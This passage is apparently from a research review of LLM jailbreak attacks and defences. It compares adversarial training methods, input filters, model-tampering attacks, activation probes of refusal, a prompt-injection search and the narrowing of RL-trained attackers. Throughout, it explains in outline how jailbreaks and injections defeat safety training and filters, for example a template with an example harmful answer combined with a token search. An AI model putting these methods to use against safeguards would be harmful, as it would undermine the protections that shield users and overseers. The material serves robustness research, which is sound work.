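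The results also vary by chance between runs. Three runs of PAIR against the CAT version of Zephyr succeeded on 42.5%, 17.5% and 5% of requests, a range that includes the 10% reported by Xhonneux and colleagues. The at-least-one rate in those runs was 70%, 40% and 55%. MIXAT's rate varied only between 12.5% and 17.5%.

Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between how well versions of Gemma resisted embedding attacks and how well they resisted GCG. They suggest that robustness tests could use embedding attacks as a proxy that takes little compute. The reported p-value of 0.0075 is what a correlation this strong would give with only four data points. Because GCG is a suffix attack, the correlation doesn't show that the proxy works for attacks that rewrite the prompt.

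### R2D2 against a template combined with token search

PAIR succeeded against R2D2 only 7.5% of the time in one test, but far more often in others. *HarmBench* had measured 48%, and *MIXAT* reported 87.5% after switching to another set of harmful requests. The likely cause, as Xhonneux and colleagues noticed, is that R2D2 refused requests phrased as commands, even "Tell me a story", but answered the same requests phrased as polite questions. Its training data consisted largely of commands, so it had apparently learned to refuse the command phrasing itself.

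Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025) then broke R2D2 completely in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*. Their attack puts the request into a hand-written template and adds a suffix of about 25 tokens. A random search changes a few neighbouring tokens of the suffix at a time and keeps each change that makes a chosen first word of the reply more likely. The search needs the model's probabilities for that word but no gradients.

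In "Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks", the standard template, a list of rules for the model to follow, worked on only 8% of 50 requests to R2D2. Adding random search raised this to 12%. The paper reasons that R2D2 had learned to refuse one prompt structure, a request followed by a suffix, and so it switches to a template containing an example of a harmful answer to imitate. This template succeeded on 90% of requests by itself and on 100% with random search.

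On Llama 2 7B, the token search contributed much more. The standard template alone never worked, but adding random search brought the success rate to 50%. Starting each search from a suffix that had worked on an easier request brought it to 100%.

Each candidate in this attack combines a template with a suffix. A search that only adds suffixes to the bare request can't produce such a prompt, and neither can a search over templates alone. Varying only one part would have badly understated the risk for both models. With the standard template fixed, the suffix search reached only a 12% success rate on R2D2. On Llama 2, the standard template never succeeded without a suffix search. The mixed attack may also transfer well between models. In *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreak attacks and defences, an attack called LLM-Adaptive, apparently the same one, had the highest average success rate, about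 43%, when prompts made for one model were tried on another.

Xhonneux and colleagues ran the attack's published code against the CAT version of Zephyr, and the attack failed on all 39 requests they could test. This is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because the standard attack had also mostly failed on R2D2 until Andriushchenko and colleagues changed the template. CAT may still lack R2D2's weakness, since R2D2 answered 42.5% of harmful requests when Xhonneux and colleagues filled the prompt with 64 examples of compliance, and the CAT model answered none.

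### Filters designed for nonsense suffixes

Developers can also protect a model without retraining it by filtering or altering prompts before they reach it. Many of these defences rely on typical features of token-search attacks: improbable text, a short harmful suffix, and an effect that disappears after small edits. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested six input defences against semantic jailbreaks, which are fluent prompts that use, for example, role play or hypothetical scenarios. The tests used 100 single-message prompts on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters.

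A perplexity filter measures how improbable a text is to a language model:

PPL(*x*) = exp(−(1/*n*) × Σ log *P*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁ … *x*ₜ₋₁))

An earlier study found that nearly 90% of GCG strings have a perplexity above 1,000, meaning that their tokens are, on average, harder to predict than a choice among 1,000 equally likely options. In the new tests, the filter's perplexity check flagged none of the semantic prompts at any of five thresholds.

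Erase-and-Check removes tokens from the end of a prompt and runs a safety filter on each shortened version. If someone adds a suffix of at most *d* tokens to a harmful request, and the defence erases up to *d* tokens, one version is the bare request. The defence is then guaranteed to do at least as well as the filter does on bare requests. A role-play story has no separate suffix to remove. Role-play attacks succeeded 13.3% of the time without the defence and 13.2% with it, whether it erased up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt.

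SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and takes a majority vote on the responses. Its designers reported that this lowered GCG's success rate to below 1%. On the semantic prompts, the average success rate rose from 13.3% to 15.2%, and on Phi-4 it rose from 24% to 38%. Pratap and colleagues suspect that the altered characters interfere with Phi-4's refusals more than with the attack.

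Four of the six models refused every prompt without any defence, so a defence couldn't improve their results. The evidence that the defences don't help therefore comes from Phi-4 and Granite 4.1. Pratap and colleagues didn't run GCG on these models, so the contrast with token attacks relies on results from other papers.

Semantic prompts can also defeat defences designed to stop them. A monitor meant to catch harmful requests split across several messages flagged only 12% of the conversations in which the attack succeeded and 15% of those in which it failed. Pratap and colleagues had to supply part of the monitor's decision rule, so these figures may understate how well the original works.

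### Training on more natural prompts

Covering more of the ways people phrase requests may matter more than changing the kind of perturbation. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*. They separate adversarial training into an inner search for the worst small change around each prompt and an average of the resulting losses over all prompts, called the risk. CAT focuses on the inner search but uses a small, fixed set of prompts.

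To get more prompts, the researchers used a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a document. They gave it the beginning of a harmful answer and had it write prompts that could have led to it. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, they generated 1,000 prompts and kept the 16 that worked best against the target. Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), then applies CAT's embedding changes to these prompts.

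The table shows success rates on 100 requests to Llama 3 8B. Best-of-N sends many randomly altered copies of a request. The at-least-one rate here also covers PAIR and repeated plain requests.

| Trained on | GCG | Best-of-N | Diffusion-written prompts | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hardening | 39% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Embedding changes (CAT) | 4% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Activation changes (LAT) | 9% | 0% | 94% | 94% |
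| MIXAT with GCG suffixes | 4% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
| Diffusion-written prompts only | 20% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| Both (DAT) | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

The diffusion-written prompts got past every earlier defence, including MIXAT, which had done well in its own tests. DAT resisted them much better, but it had been trained on prompts from the same kind of generator. PAIR, which neither method used in training, succeeded 8% of the time against DAT and 3% of the time against MIXAT with GCG suffixes.

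The researchers prove that if the loss never exceeds *M*, and the generator's prompts differ from real ones by an average of at most *ε* in total variation, the true risk is within 2*Mε* of the risk measured on generated prompts. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of prompts. With *M* = 1 and *ε* = 0.1, the two risks differ by at most 0.2. Nobody knows *ε*, because nobody can list all the prompts that real users might write.

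Another experiment used the same generator but varied which prompts went into training. The model resisted 78% of diffusion-written attacks when trained on the 16 most effective prompts per behaviour, but only 39% when trained on the 16 least effective. Both sets came from the same representation, so much of the protection depended on how the researchers scored and selected prompts.

### Weak training, model size and chance

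Some gaps in the cross-tests reflect weak training. *MIXAT* trained Qwen2.5-32B on paraphrases, but 35% of paraphrases still worked afterwards, so GCG's 80% success rate on that model can't be attributed to the representation alone. This problem doesn't arise for R2D2 or the paraphrase-trained versions of Zephyr and Llama 3, where the attacks used in training succeed only 0% to 2.5% of the time.

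The same representation can also give very different protection depending on the training run. *MIXAT* reports an at-least-one rate of 40% for the released LAT version of Llama 3, but 67.5% for its own version retrained with the public code. Generating all the training attacks on the original model in advance, instead of during training, raised the at-least-one rate of *MIXAT*'s own method on Llama 3 from 25% to 55%.

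Embedding training reduced GCG's success rate on Qwen2.5-32B from 70% to 12.5%, but PAIR's only from 97.5% to 65%. Smaller models showed much the same pattern, so their size does not fully explain it. Models of the same size can also respond differently to the same training. After MIXAT training, the at-least-one rate was 15% on Zephyr-7B and 52.5% on Mistral 7B.

When each method has only one hardened model, it is harder to rule out that chance in training caused the differences between them. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compared 150 models and found that vulnerability to individual prompts had a correlation of 0.81 between models trained with the same data recipe, so about a third of the variation was not shared. On the tenth of prompts that worked best against one model, another model with the same recipe was on average 93% as vulnerable. Random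 differences between models could therefore explain small gaps in the tables, but probably not one as large as R2D2's.

Gaps can also appear without any change of representation. For *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), researchers trained Gemma 3 27B to behave consistently under several kinds of pressure from a prompt. Training it only on jailbreaks also made it much less sycophantic, but training it to stay calm in frustrating conversations raised the jailbreak success rate from 49% to 87%. The researchers think training against one threat also protects against another when both call for the same correction, and can make the model more vulnerable when they call for opposite ones.

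At least one defence shows almost no gap. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) selects and rescales some of a model's attention heads, the components that pass information between token positions. It rejected an average of 97.2% of attacks across several families when trained only on GCG attacks, 98.3% when trained only on human-written jailbreaks, and 96.4% when trained only on plain harmful requests. It wrongly refused about 10% to 11% of the harmless requests in a test for excessive refusal. The result for one family could be weaker than these averages, but the averages suggest that the gaps depend on both the attacks used in training and what the training changes inside the model.

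## Comparisons of different searches on the same models

Cross-tests of hardened models show only indirectly what a search missed during training. Researchers can also run several searches on the same models and compare the results. These comparisons usually report one average success rate per search, which doesn't show whether the searches succeed on the same requests.

### What an average success rate hides

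In this hypothetical example, three searches each look for attacks that get a model to answer the same 100 harmful requests. The table groups the requests by which searches succeeded.

| Number of requests | Free-form search | Template search | Token-gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 10 | Yes | No | No |
| 6 | No | Yes | No |
| 8 | No | No | Yes |
| 46 | No | No | No |
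| Success rate | 40% | 36% | 8% |

A tester who can run only two searches would succeed on more requests by pairing the free-form search with the token-gradient search (48) than with the template search (46), even though the token-gradient search has by far the lowest success rate. This is because most of the template search's successes are on requests where the free-form search also succeeds, while the token-gradient search's are all on requests where it fails.

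Comparing success rates across models doesn't reveal the overlap either. Suppose each of several rounds of safety training shrinks the first four rows by the same proportion. The three success rates then fall by that proportion too, so they correlate perfectly across versions of the model, even though the token-gradient search still shares no successes with the other two.

### Equal tests, equal fluency and equal budgets

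The papers that preceded *HarmBench* used at least nine different test setups, so nobody could compare their success rates. The length of the model's reply alone could change a rate by up to 30% with the phrase-matching judges common at the time. *HarmBench* fixed the requests, the judge and the reply length (512 tokens), and ran 18 attack methods on 33 models. Every attack had a low success rate on at least one model, and no model resisted all the attacks. Success rates were similar for large and small models of the same family but varied widely between families, so a ranking of attacks on one family may not hold for another.

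*HarmBench* didn't equalise the attacks' computing costs or require their prompts to look natural. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, put five attacks under the same fluency limit and counted the computation each one used. They measured fluency with a bigram model, which estimates how likely token *b* is to follow token *a* from counts of token pairs in a trillion tokens of text:

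*P*(*b* | *a*) = *C*(*a*, *b*) / *C*(*a*)

Here *C*(*a*, *b*) is how often the pair occurs and *C*(*a*) is how often *a* occurs. The actual calculation adds 1 to each pair's count, so that a pair missing from the text doesn't get a probability of zero. A prompt passes if every stretch of eight tokens has a perplexity below 38,276. This is a lenient limit, chosen to let through 99.9% of normal text.

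Even so, the filter stopped almost all standard GCG prompts, so Boreiko and colleagues adapted each attack to it. For example, they let GCG sample only token swaps that pass the filter. They also adapted the random token search inside a hand-written template that had completely broken R2D2. The table shows success rates on 300 harmful requests.

| Attack | What it varies | Average of ten models, no limit | Average of ten models, adapted to the limit | Llama 3.1 8B, adapted to the limit |
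|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template with random token search | A suffix inside a fixed template | 89% | 82% | 96% |
| GCG | A suffix | 28% | 24% | 7% |
| AutoDAN | Readable text before the request | 22% | 19% | 2% |
| PAIR | The wording of the whole request | 13% | 13% | 3% |
| BEAST | A suffix built from tokens the model considers likely | 10% | 10% | 6% |

Boreiko and colleagues conclude that token searches clearly outperform attacks that use language models to write the prompt. Their results strongly support this only for the token search inside a template. GCG beat AutoDAN by five percentage points on average, but did worse on Gemma 2 2B (30% versus 50%) and Starling 7B (56% versus 64%). PAIR used Mixtral 8x7B as its attacker, and a stronger model might have done better.

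A shared fluency limit also affects which attacks every search can find. The filter used bigram counts from text that was nominally all English. It rejected 69% of the harmful requests when they were translated into Finnish and 60% in Hungarian, but none in Chinese or Korean. A search under this limit could therefore do little to test a model in Finnish.

The type of filter also affects how much computation an attack needs. On 50 requests to Llama 2 7B, the template attack succeeded 62% of the time against both the bigram filter and a filter based on Llama 2's own perplexity, but it needed 4.5 times as much computation against the perplexity filter. A tester with a small compute budget could mistake this difference for robustness.

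Budgets are difficult to equalise when attacks work in different ways. Martignago, Pagliuso Neto and Miers (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Automated Red Teaming in LLMs*, gave three attacks 500 iterations each on Llama 3.1 8B, using 18 harmful requests:

- GPTFuzzer has a language model mutate a pool of 25 jailbreak templates written by people. It succeeded on 15 requests.
- PAPILLON also has a language model write and revise prompts, but starts with an empty pool. It succeeded on four.
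- AttnGCG is a version of GCG that also tries to increase the model's attention to the suffix. It succeeded on one.

An iteration is a round of token swaps for AttnGCG, a new template tried on all 18 requests for GPTFuzzer, and a single query for PAPILLON. For each request, the final judge evaluated one response from AttnGCG and one from PAPILLON, but it evaluated GPTFuzzer's apparent successes until it confirmed one, so GPTFuzzer could have more than one chance. With only 18 requests, the difference between four successes and one could easily be chance, though GPTFuzzer's lead is too large to be explained that way.

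Representation probably explains little of GPTFuzzer's lead over PAPILLON, because both search over text written by a language model. Martignago and colleagues attribute the lead largely to GPTFuzzer's human-written templates, which may have worked on Llama 3.1 with little change. PAPILLON also wasted some of its budget because the model that rewrote its prompts sometimes refused to work on a harmful request. A newer model refused much more often when the researchers tried it as the rewriter. A search can therefore miss vulnerabilities because of the safety training of the model that writes its prompts.

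The two comparisons had similar results on Llama 3.1 8B, despite using different requests and judges. Suffix searches on the bare request succeeded 5% to 10% of the time, and attacks that used human-written templates succeeded 83% to 97% of the time. Neither comparison includes the templates without a search, so it's unclear how much the search added.

### Giving a search more structure

*ASTRA* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a red-teaming system entered in a competition between attackers and defenders of AI coding assistants. In one tournament, the system chose among fixed prompt categories using a bandit algorithm, which favours options that have worked so far but keeps trying others. In the next, it used a structured map of the subject with several dimensions, such as the type of malicious software, each branching from broad classes into specific cases. The system picks a case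 from each dimension, has a language model write a prompt that combines them, and uses the result to estimate which branches to explore next. On requests for help with malicious software, its success rate against one defender, Blue-C, rose from 22% to over 90%.

Several other things changed between the tournaments or may have changed:

- The map gained links that break a harmful task into steps that each look harmless, and links from general types of harm to recent examples that a model may not know about.
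- When a model refused, the system could now ask for its reasoning and reword the prompt to exploit gaps in it.
- The new design included a judge trained specially for the task.
- The defenders were anonymous, and Xu and colleagues matched them between tournaments by the wording of their refusals. They could have matched Blue-C wrongly, or its developers could have changed the model.

Xu and colleagues also removed one component at a time in tests on other models, which gives better evidence about the causes. Against a model protected by circuit breakers, the complete system succeeded 90% of the time. Its success rate fell to 70% without the reworded follow-ups, 54% without the harmless-looking steps, and 45% without the recent examples. Removing the steps or the examples narrows the range of prompts the system can write, so the representation mattered more than the follow-ups on this model.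 On CodeLlama 7B, removing either the follow-ups or the recent examples lowered the success rate by 48 percentage points.

The search algorithm seems to have mattered less. In a simulation, the old and new algorithms chose among the same 30 types of prompt. The new one found weaknesses faster over the first 100 to 300 conversations, but their final success rates were similar.

On a second task, getting the assistants to write insecure code, success against Blue-C fell by about 20%. Xu and colleagues attribute this mainly to their judge. When they tested the judge on code from a model trained to reason about safety policies, only 20% of the samples it flagged were insecure.

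### Input attacks and tampering on 65 models

None of these comparisons includes changes to activations. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared five attacks on a model's input with six that tamper with the model itself. The study used 65 models: eight versions of Llama 3 8B saved during training with each of eight unlearning methods to suppress dangerous biology knowledge, plus one published model.

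The input attacks were GCG, AutoPrompt, BEAST, a modified PAIR and a fixed introduction written by hand. Two of the tampering attacks changed vectors inside the model, one at the embeddings and one at layer 5. The other four changed the model's weights. One removed the 15% of weights judged least important, and another briefly fine-tuned the model on harmless general text from Wikipedia. The last two fine-tuned it on biology papers, one by updating all the weights and the other by training a small set of added weights (LoRA).

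Each attack had to find a single change that worked for every question in a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge. This requirement makes it much harder for an embedding-space attack to insert the answers, the problem that undermined earlier audits of unlearning. The table shows test accuracy for the best version from five of the methods. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Unlearning method | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack |
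|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting (circuit breakers) | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM, which imitates a model without the knowledge | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU, which disrupts activations on dangerous text | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| TAR, which trains against fine-tuning attacks | 28% | 29% | 36% |

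TAR resisted tampering best, but its models had lost much of their ability to write fluently. The best input attack also raised the original model's score by five percentage points, even though that model hadn't unlearned anything, so small gains don't necessarily mean that an attack recovered knowledge.

The larger gains came from fine-tuning. A single training step on 64 excerpts from harmless biology papers raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. Those excerpts didn't teach the dangerous material, so the models had probably kept much of it.

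### Three components and separate clusters

Che and colleagues calculated how much each of the 11 attacks raised each model's accuracy. They used principal component analysis, which finds a few underlying quantities whose weighted sums reproduce the results as closely as possible. Three components accounted for 89% of the variation. Yet attacks with similar algorithms clustered together, and the results of GCG and AutoPrompt had a correlation of 0.88 across the models.

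Both findings can be true. Suppose two quantities, *u* and *v*, fully describe a model's weaknesses. GCG gains 3*u* + *v*, AutoPrompt gains 3.2*u* + *v*, and fine-tuning gains *u* + 5*v*. Two components then account for all the variation in these gains, but GCG and AutoPrompt still form a cluster because they weight *u* and *v* in almost the same way.

The 89% is weaker evidence of a shared weakness than it may seem. The analysis didn't put the attacks on a common scale, so those with the largest gains had the most influence. For the best version from each method, the strongest tampering attack gained 8 to 47 percentage points and the strongest input attack only 1 to 14, so the components may mainly describe the fine-tuning attacks. The eight versions of a model also came from one training run, so they probably had similar weaknesses. The analysis used each model's average accuracy, which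 doesn't show whether two attacks recovered answers to the same questions.

The five input attacks correlated strongly with each other (0.78 to 0.97). Che and colleagues suggest that the attacks exploit similar vulnerabilities, but the experiment also made them more alike. PAIR normally rewrites each request, but here it had to write one suffix for all the questions, which removed much of its difference from a suffix search.

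The results didn't cluster exactly by representation. Removing weights and fine-tuning on Wikipedia text both change the model, but their results resembled those of input attacks that use no gradients.

### Prediction and upper bounds

Tampering could help someone who tests a text-only service by predicting which models are most vulnerable to input attacks, or by giving an upper bound on how well input attacks can do. Suppose input attacks gain 5, 10 and 15 percentage points on three models. A tampering attack that gains 1, 2 and 3 points on the same models predicts those results perfectly but doesn't give an upper bound. A tampering attack that gains 40 points on every model gives an upper bound but doesn't show which model is most vulnerable.

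In Che and colleagues' tests, gains from embedding changes, activation changes, removing weights and fine-tuning on Wikipedia text all correlated with gains from input attacks. A different attack, fine-tuning on biology papers, gave the upper bound. The better of its two versions matched or beat the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models.

The UK AI Security Institute then tested the models with an input attack that it kept secret from the researchers outside the institute. Fine-tuning matched or beat this attack on 60 of the 65 models. The correlations were weaker than before, and only weight removal and fine-tuning on Wikipedia text still clearly predicted the results. The evidence that activation attacks can predict an unfamiliar input attack is therefore weak.

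The upper bound is not guaranteed to hold. A search that can set every activation freely can reproduce the effect of any input, but fine-tuning changes the model and isn't designed to reproduce the effects of particular inputs. The input attacks in this comparison may also have been weak, because GCG ran for only 10 to 50 rounds per attack, compared with 500 in a typical run. The bound can also be very loose. With representation rerouting, tampering raised accuracy to 66%, while the best known input attack reached only 28%.

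Che and colleagues also used linear regression to predict each model's results against the strongest input attack from its results against a few other attacks. With four predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77 when all four were input attacks and 0.83 when they could include tampering attacks. Each figure comes from the best combination of attacks, and the larger pool offers more combinations, so some of the improvement could be luck. The researchers suspect that the test understates the value of tampering attacks, because an unforeseen attack may resemble the known ones less than GCG resembles AutoPrompt. Tampering results didn't help predict the average success of input attacks.

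In a second experiment, Che and colleagues used nine versions of Llama 3 8B, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to answer everything. They found no reliable correlation between the results of tampering and input attacks, though with nine models they could have detected only a strong one. Fine-tuning beat the best of the five input attacks on all eight models trained to refuse, but it generally didn't beat Cascade, a private attack from Haize Labs that holds a conversation over several turns. Fine-tuning therefore didn't give a reliable upper bound for an attack that varied something the five input attacks had kept fixed. Tampering results did correlate with Cascade's, so in this experiment they were more useful for predicting Cascade's success than for bounding it.

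### One weakness or several

Some researchers have examined the activations that successful jailbreaks produce, because success rates don't show whether different searches exploit the same weakness. Arditi and colleagues' work on the refusal direction suggests a shared weakness. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reports that they found this direction in 13 chat models, and that GCG suffixes succeed by suppressing the model's activity along it. If every jailbreak worked this way, training against one kind of attack might protect against the rest.

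Later studies measure a model's recognition of harm separately from its tendency to refuse. *HARC* (2026) tracked both signals while a model read three kinds of jailbreak. DAN, a well-known role-play prompt, suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal intact. With PAIR, the refusal signal was active, but the model represented the request as harmless. CodeAttack suppressed both signals, and the harm signal returned only during the reply, after the model had begun to comply.

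These differences affect what a search can find. A token-gradient search that scores suffixes by how far they suppress the refusal direction, like the one Cakar and colleagues tested, would score PAIR's successful prompts poorly. But the two signals are separate only at some layers. *HARC* found that they had merged at others, so whether the attacks appear to share a weakness depends partly on which layers researchers examine.

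*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) examined the attack that prefills the start of the model's reply. The models recognised harm as strongly in the requests they answered as in those they refused, yet refusals fell to chance level. Because the attack acts on the reply, it leaves the prompt's activations unchanged, and a monitor that reads only those activations would still detect the harmful request. The paper notes that this protection applies only to attacks on the reply.

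*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) used a version of Llama 3 8B trained to refuse through several directions, so that suppressing one would not stop it from refusing. GCG, which searches over tokens, weakened all five of the directions the researchers measured by only 10% to 15%. AutoDAN and PAIR, which search over text, weakened the first two by 53% to 58% and the other three by 25% to 45%. A model without this training might not show the same pattern.

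Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested more kinds of attack, running 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 35 methods on five open models. For each model, they trained probes, small classifiers that use the activations at the prompt's last token to predict whether an attempt will succeed. On new prompts from attack methods included in the training data, the probes were right at least 70% of the time for every model and more than 80% for three of them, where guessing would score 50%.

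Kirch and colleagues then took the ten most successful methods, trained probes on nine at a time, and tested them on the tenth. Accuracy on the tenth method was usually below 70% and often worse than guessing. The exception was a Mistral model without safety training. They conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt.

Another explanation is that the probes learned to recognise the attack methods. On Llama 3.1 8B, the median method succeeded 4% of the time and the best 40%. A probe could score well by identifying the method and predicting its usual result, which wouldn't help with a method absent from its training data. Training probes to separate successes from failures within a single method would remove this shortcut. Kirch and colleagues also acknowledge that a universal feature could exist in a form their probes can't detect.

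Steering a model's activations in the direction a probe associated with success nearly doubled the rate at which models answered plain harmful requests, so the probes had picked up something that affects behaviour. But the original jailbreaks may not have worked through the same change. When Mishra and colleagues compared steering with prompts full of answered requests, both suppressed refusals but produced different internal states.

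Che and colleagues' three components are compatible with separate weaknesses. Their analysis describes how vulnerability varies between models, while Kirch and colleagues' probes compare prompts within one model. If an unlearning or safety method reduced every weakness at once, the success rates of different attacks would rise and fall together across models, even if each attack exploited a different weakness.

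## How varied the attacks are that each search produces

Testers can cover more weaknesses by combining searches that exploit different ones. A single search may also find many kinds of attack, or it may repeat one kind, and its success rate doesn't show which. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an earlier attacker that succeeded nearly every time but with almost no variety. By contrast, the most varied of the existing attackers compared in *CoFiBreak* (2026) succeeded on only 11% of requests to Claude Opus 4.6, even with ten tries per request.

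### How researchers measure variety

The simplest measures of variety count shared words. Self-BLEU, described in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025), counts the short runs of words each text shares with the others. A token-gradient search would look extremely varied by this measure, because two nonsense suffixes rarely share any words even if they affect the model in the same way.

Other measures use an encoder, a model that turns a whole text into one vector and gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. The distance between two texts with vectors *u* and *v* is

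1 − (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖‖*v*‖)

which is 0 if the vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. Researchers usually report the average over all pairs of attacks. A third approach sorts the attacks into categories and counts how many categories contain at least one, such as the cells filled in a Rainbow Teaming archive or the tactics used from a list.

Like an attack search, each measure of variety relies on a representation of the attack, which may be a set of word sequences, a vector or a label. The measure counts two attacks with the same representation as identical, so it misses any differences that the representation leaves out.

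Consider two invented sets of six prompts. The prompts in set A all tell the same role-play story, but each asks for help with a different crime. Those in set B all ask for help with forging documents, using six different tactics. An encoder that responds mainly to subject matter could give these results:

| Measure | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Average embedding distance | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Number of tactics | 1 | 6 |
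| Cells filled in a grid of crimes and tactics | 6 | 6 |

Set A is more varied by the first measure, set B is more varied by the second, and the third doesn't distinguish them. None of the measures shows whether all 12 prompts are single messages in English.

Researchers can reduce the subject's influence by comparing only attacks on the same request, or by replacing the harmful goal with a placeholder before encoding the text. The result still depends on which other features the encoder represents. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* warns that optimising for embedding distance doesn't necessarily produce variety in attack style or type of harm.

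### Working through a list of techniques

*AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) studies prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or other content that an AI agent reads. Its search works through a list of 132 ways to write such instructions, grouped into 34 techniques. An attacker model writes one injection for each entry, then tries up to three variants of any injection that fails.

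On one set of agent tasks, AutoPI succeeded in 42.9% of scenarios, and its successful attacks covered 31 of the 34 techniques. Climbing the Hill, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, succeeded in 84.1% but covered only 21 techniques. More than 99% of its successful attacks included a claim of authority.

The comparison favours AutoPI because the same list guides its search and defines the score. To reduce this problem, Damianakis and Psounis had a separate model label the successful texts, with no indication of which search had produced each one. In samples of 98 successes from each search, AutoPI covered an average of 22.9 techniques, compared with 20.4 for its closest rival, PIMiner. When variety was measured by embedding distance, which search scored higher depended on the encoder. AutoPI led by 0.47 to 0.45 with one encoder, but with another PIMiner scored 0.53 and AutoPI no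 more than 0.50.

On a second set of tasks, the two measures of variety ranked PIMiner and AutoPI in opposite orders, as in the invented example. In samples of eight successes, PIMiner's attacks covered 16.9 techniques and AutoPI's 8.8, but AutoPI's were further apart in embedding space (0.61 versus 0.57). PIMiner combined about five techniques in each injection, while AutoPI averaged fewer than two, so PIMiner's attacks could cover many techniques and still resemble each other. These figures are rough because no search had more than 13 labelled successes on these tasks.

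### Attackers that narrow as they train

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that two recent techniques for preserving variety during GRPO training didn't stop their attackers from narrowing to fewer kinds of attack. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) measured this loss of variety in three training runs, with Qwen2.5-14B as the attacker and Phi-4-mini as the defender.

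Each run had 12 rounds, and each round updated the attacker twice and the defender once. Before each of its updates, the attacker wrote 16 attacks on each of 96 harmful requests. Its only reward was a classifier's verdict on whether the attack had worked. To track variety, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks on each of 26 other requests after every update. If *d*(*b*) is the average embedding distance between the attacks on request *b*, the share of variety that remains is

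Σ *d*(*b*) after training / Σ *d*(*b*) before training

where both sums cover the same requests.

After 12 rounds, the three attackers' spread had fallen to 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 of its original value. The success rate of their first attack on each request, tested against the original defender, had risen from 4% to 85%, from 0% to 58% and from 0% to 77%. Two of the attackers became more varied before narrowing, reaching 1.41 and 1.66 times their original spread in the first two updates. Tava decided to stop training after seeing the spread fall below the study's threshold of 0.75, which makes the evidence of narrowing look somewhat stronger than it is.

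Some of the decline occurred because the attacks grew longer during training, and longer attacks tend to be closer together in embedding space. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the final figures were 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72.

Attackers with similar scores can also use quite different mixes of tactics. By the last update, 79% of the first attacker's successes presented the request as fiction or a hypothetical. The third attacker had almost the same spread, but only 32% of its successes used that tactic, and three other tactics accounted for between 17% and 30% each. The tactic labels came from an automatic comparison with seven short descriptions, and nobody checked them by hand.

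### Where the narrowing comes from

In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) looked for the cause by training three more attackers. The first faced a defender that also trained, as before, and the second faced one that never changed. The third had half the learning rate, so each update changed it less.

| Version | Spread after 12 updates | Spread after 24 updates | Attacks that succeeded after 12 updates | Attacks that succeeded after 24 updates |
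|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training defender | 0.89 | 0.55 | 50% | 84% |
| Fixed defender | 0.50 | 0.52 | 61% | 67% |
| Half learning rate | 0.995 | 0.71 | 16% | 53% |

Halving the learning rate seemed to prevent the narrowing over the 12 updates originally planned, but by update 24 this attacker had lost about 30% of its spread. The lower rate had delayed both the narrowing and the attacker's progress. At the few checkpoints where 50% to 60% of attacks succeeded, the average spread was 0.71 with half the learning rate and 0.87 with the normal rate and a defender that was also being trained.

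The attacker facing a fixed defender narrowed soonest, so narrowing doesn't require a changing defender. But each version ran only once, and chance had a large effect early on. The first two versions had identical settings for their first two updates, yet their spreads differed by 0.16 after the second.

Tava thinks the reward is the likely source. A reward based only on success gives a copy of an earlier attack as much credit as a new one. In all 72 updates of the three earlier runs, the successful attacks were closer together than the attacks as a whole. Over the first 12 updates of the new runs, an attack was 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to succeed if the most similar attack from the previous round had succeeded.

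Attacks with a modest advantage in success rate can take over this way. Between updates 7 and 12 with the training defender, attacks that began with the most common four words succeeded 35% of the time, and the others 21%. If the two groups started out equally common and each round reproduced attacks in proportion to their success, the ratio between them would grow by a factor of 0.35/0.21 = 1.67 per round, and the first group would make up 93% of all attacks after five rounds. GRPO is more complicated than this, but in the experiment the most common opening did spread to between 83% and 88% of training attacks by the last four updates. Tava hasn't yet tested the explanation by changing the reward.

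The choice of measure mattered here too. Embedding spread fell by 30% to 48%, but a measure based on shared three-word phrases barely changed in any of the three versions, because attacks on the same request had shared few such phrases to begin with. In one of the earlier runs, the attacks within each tactic grew more alike while the mix of tactics became more balanced, so a tester who looked only at the balance of tactics would have concluded that variety had increased.

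### How instructions direct a search

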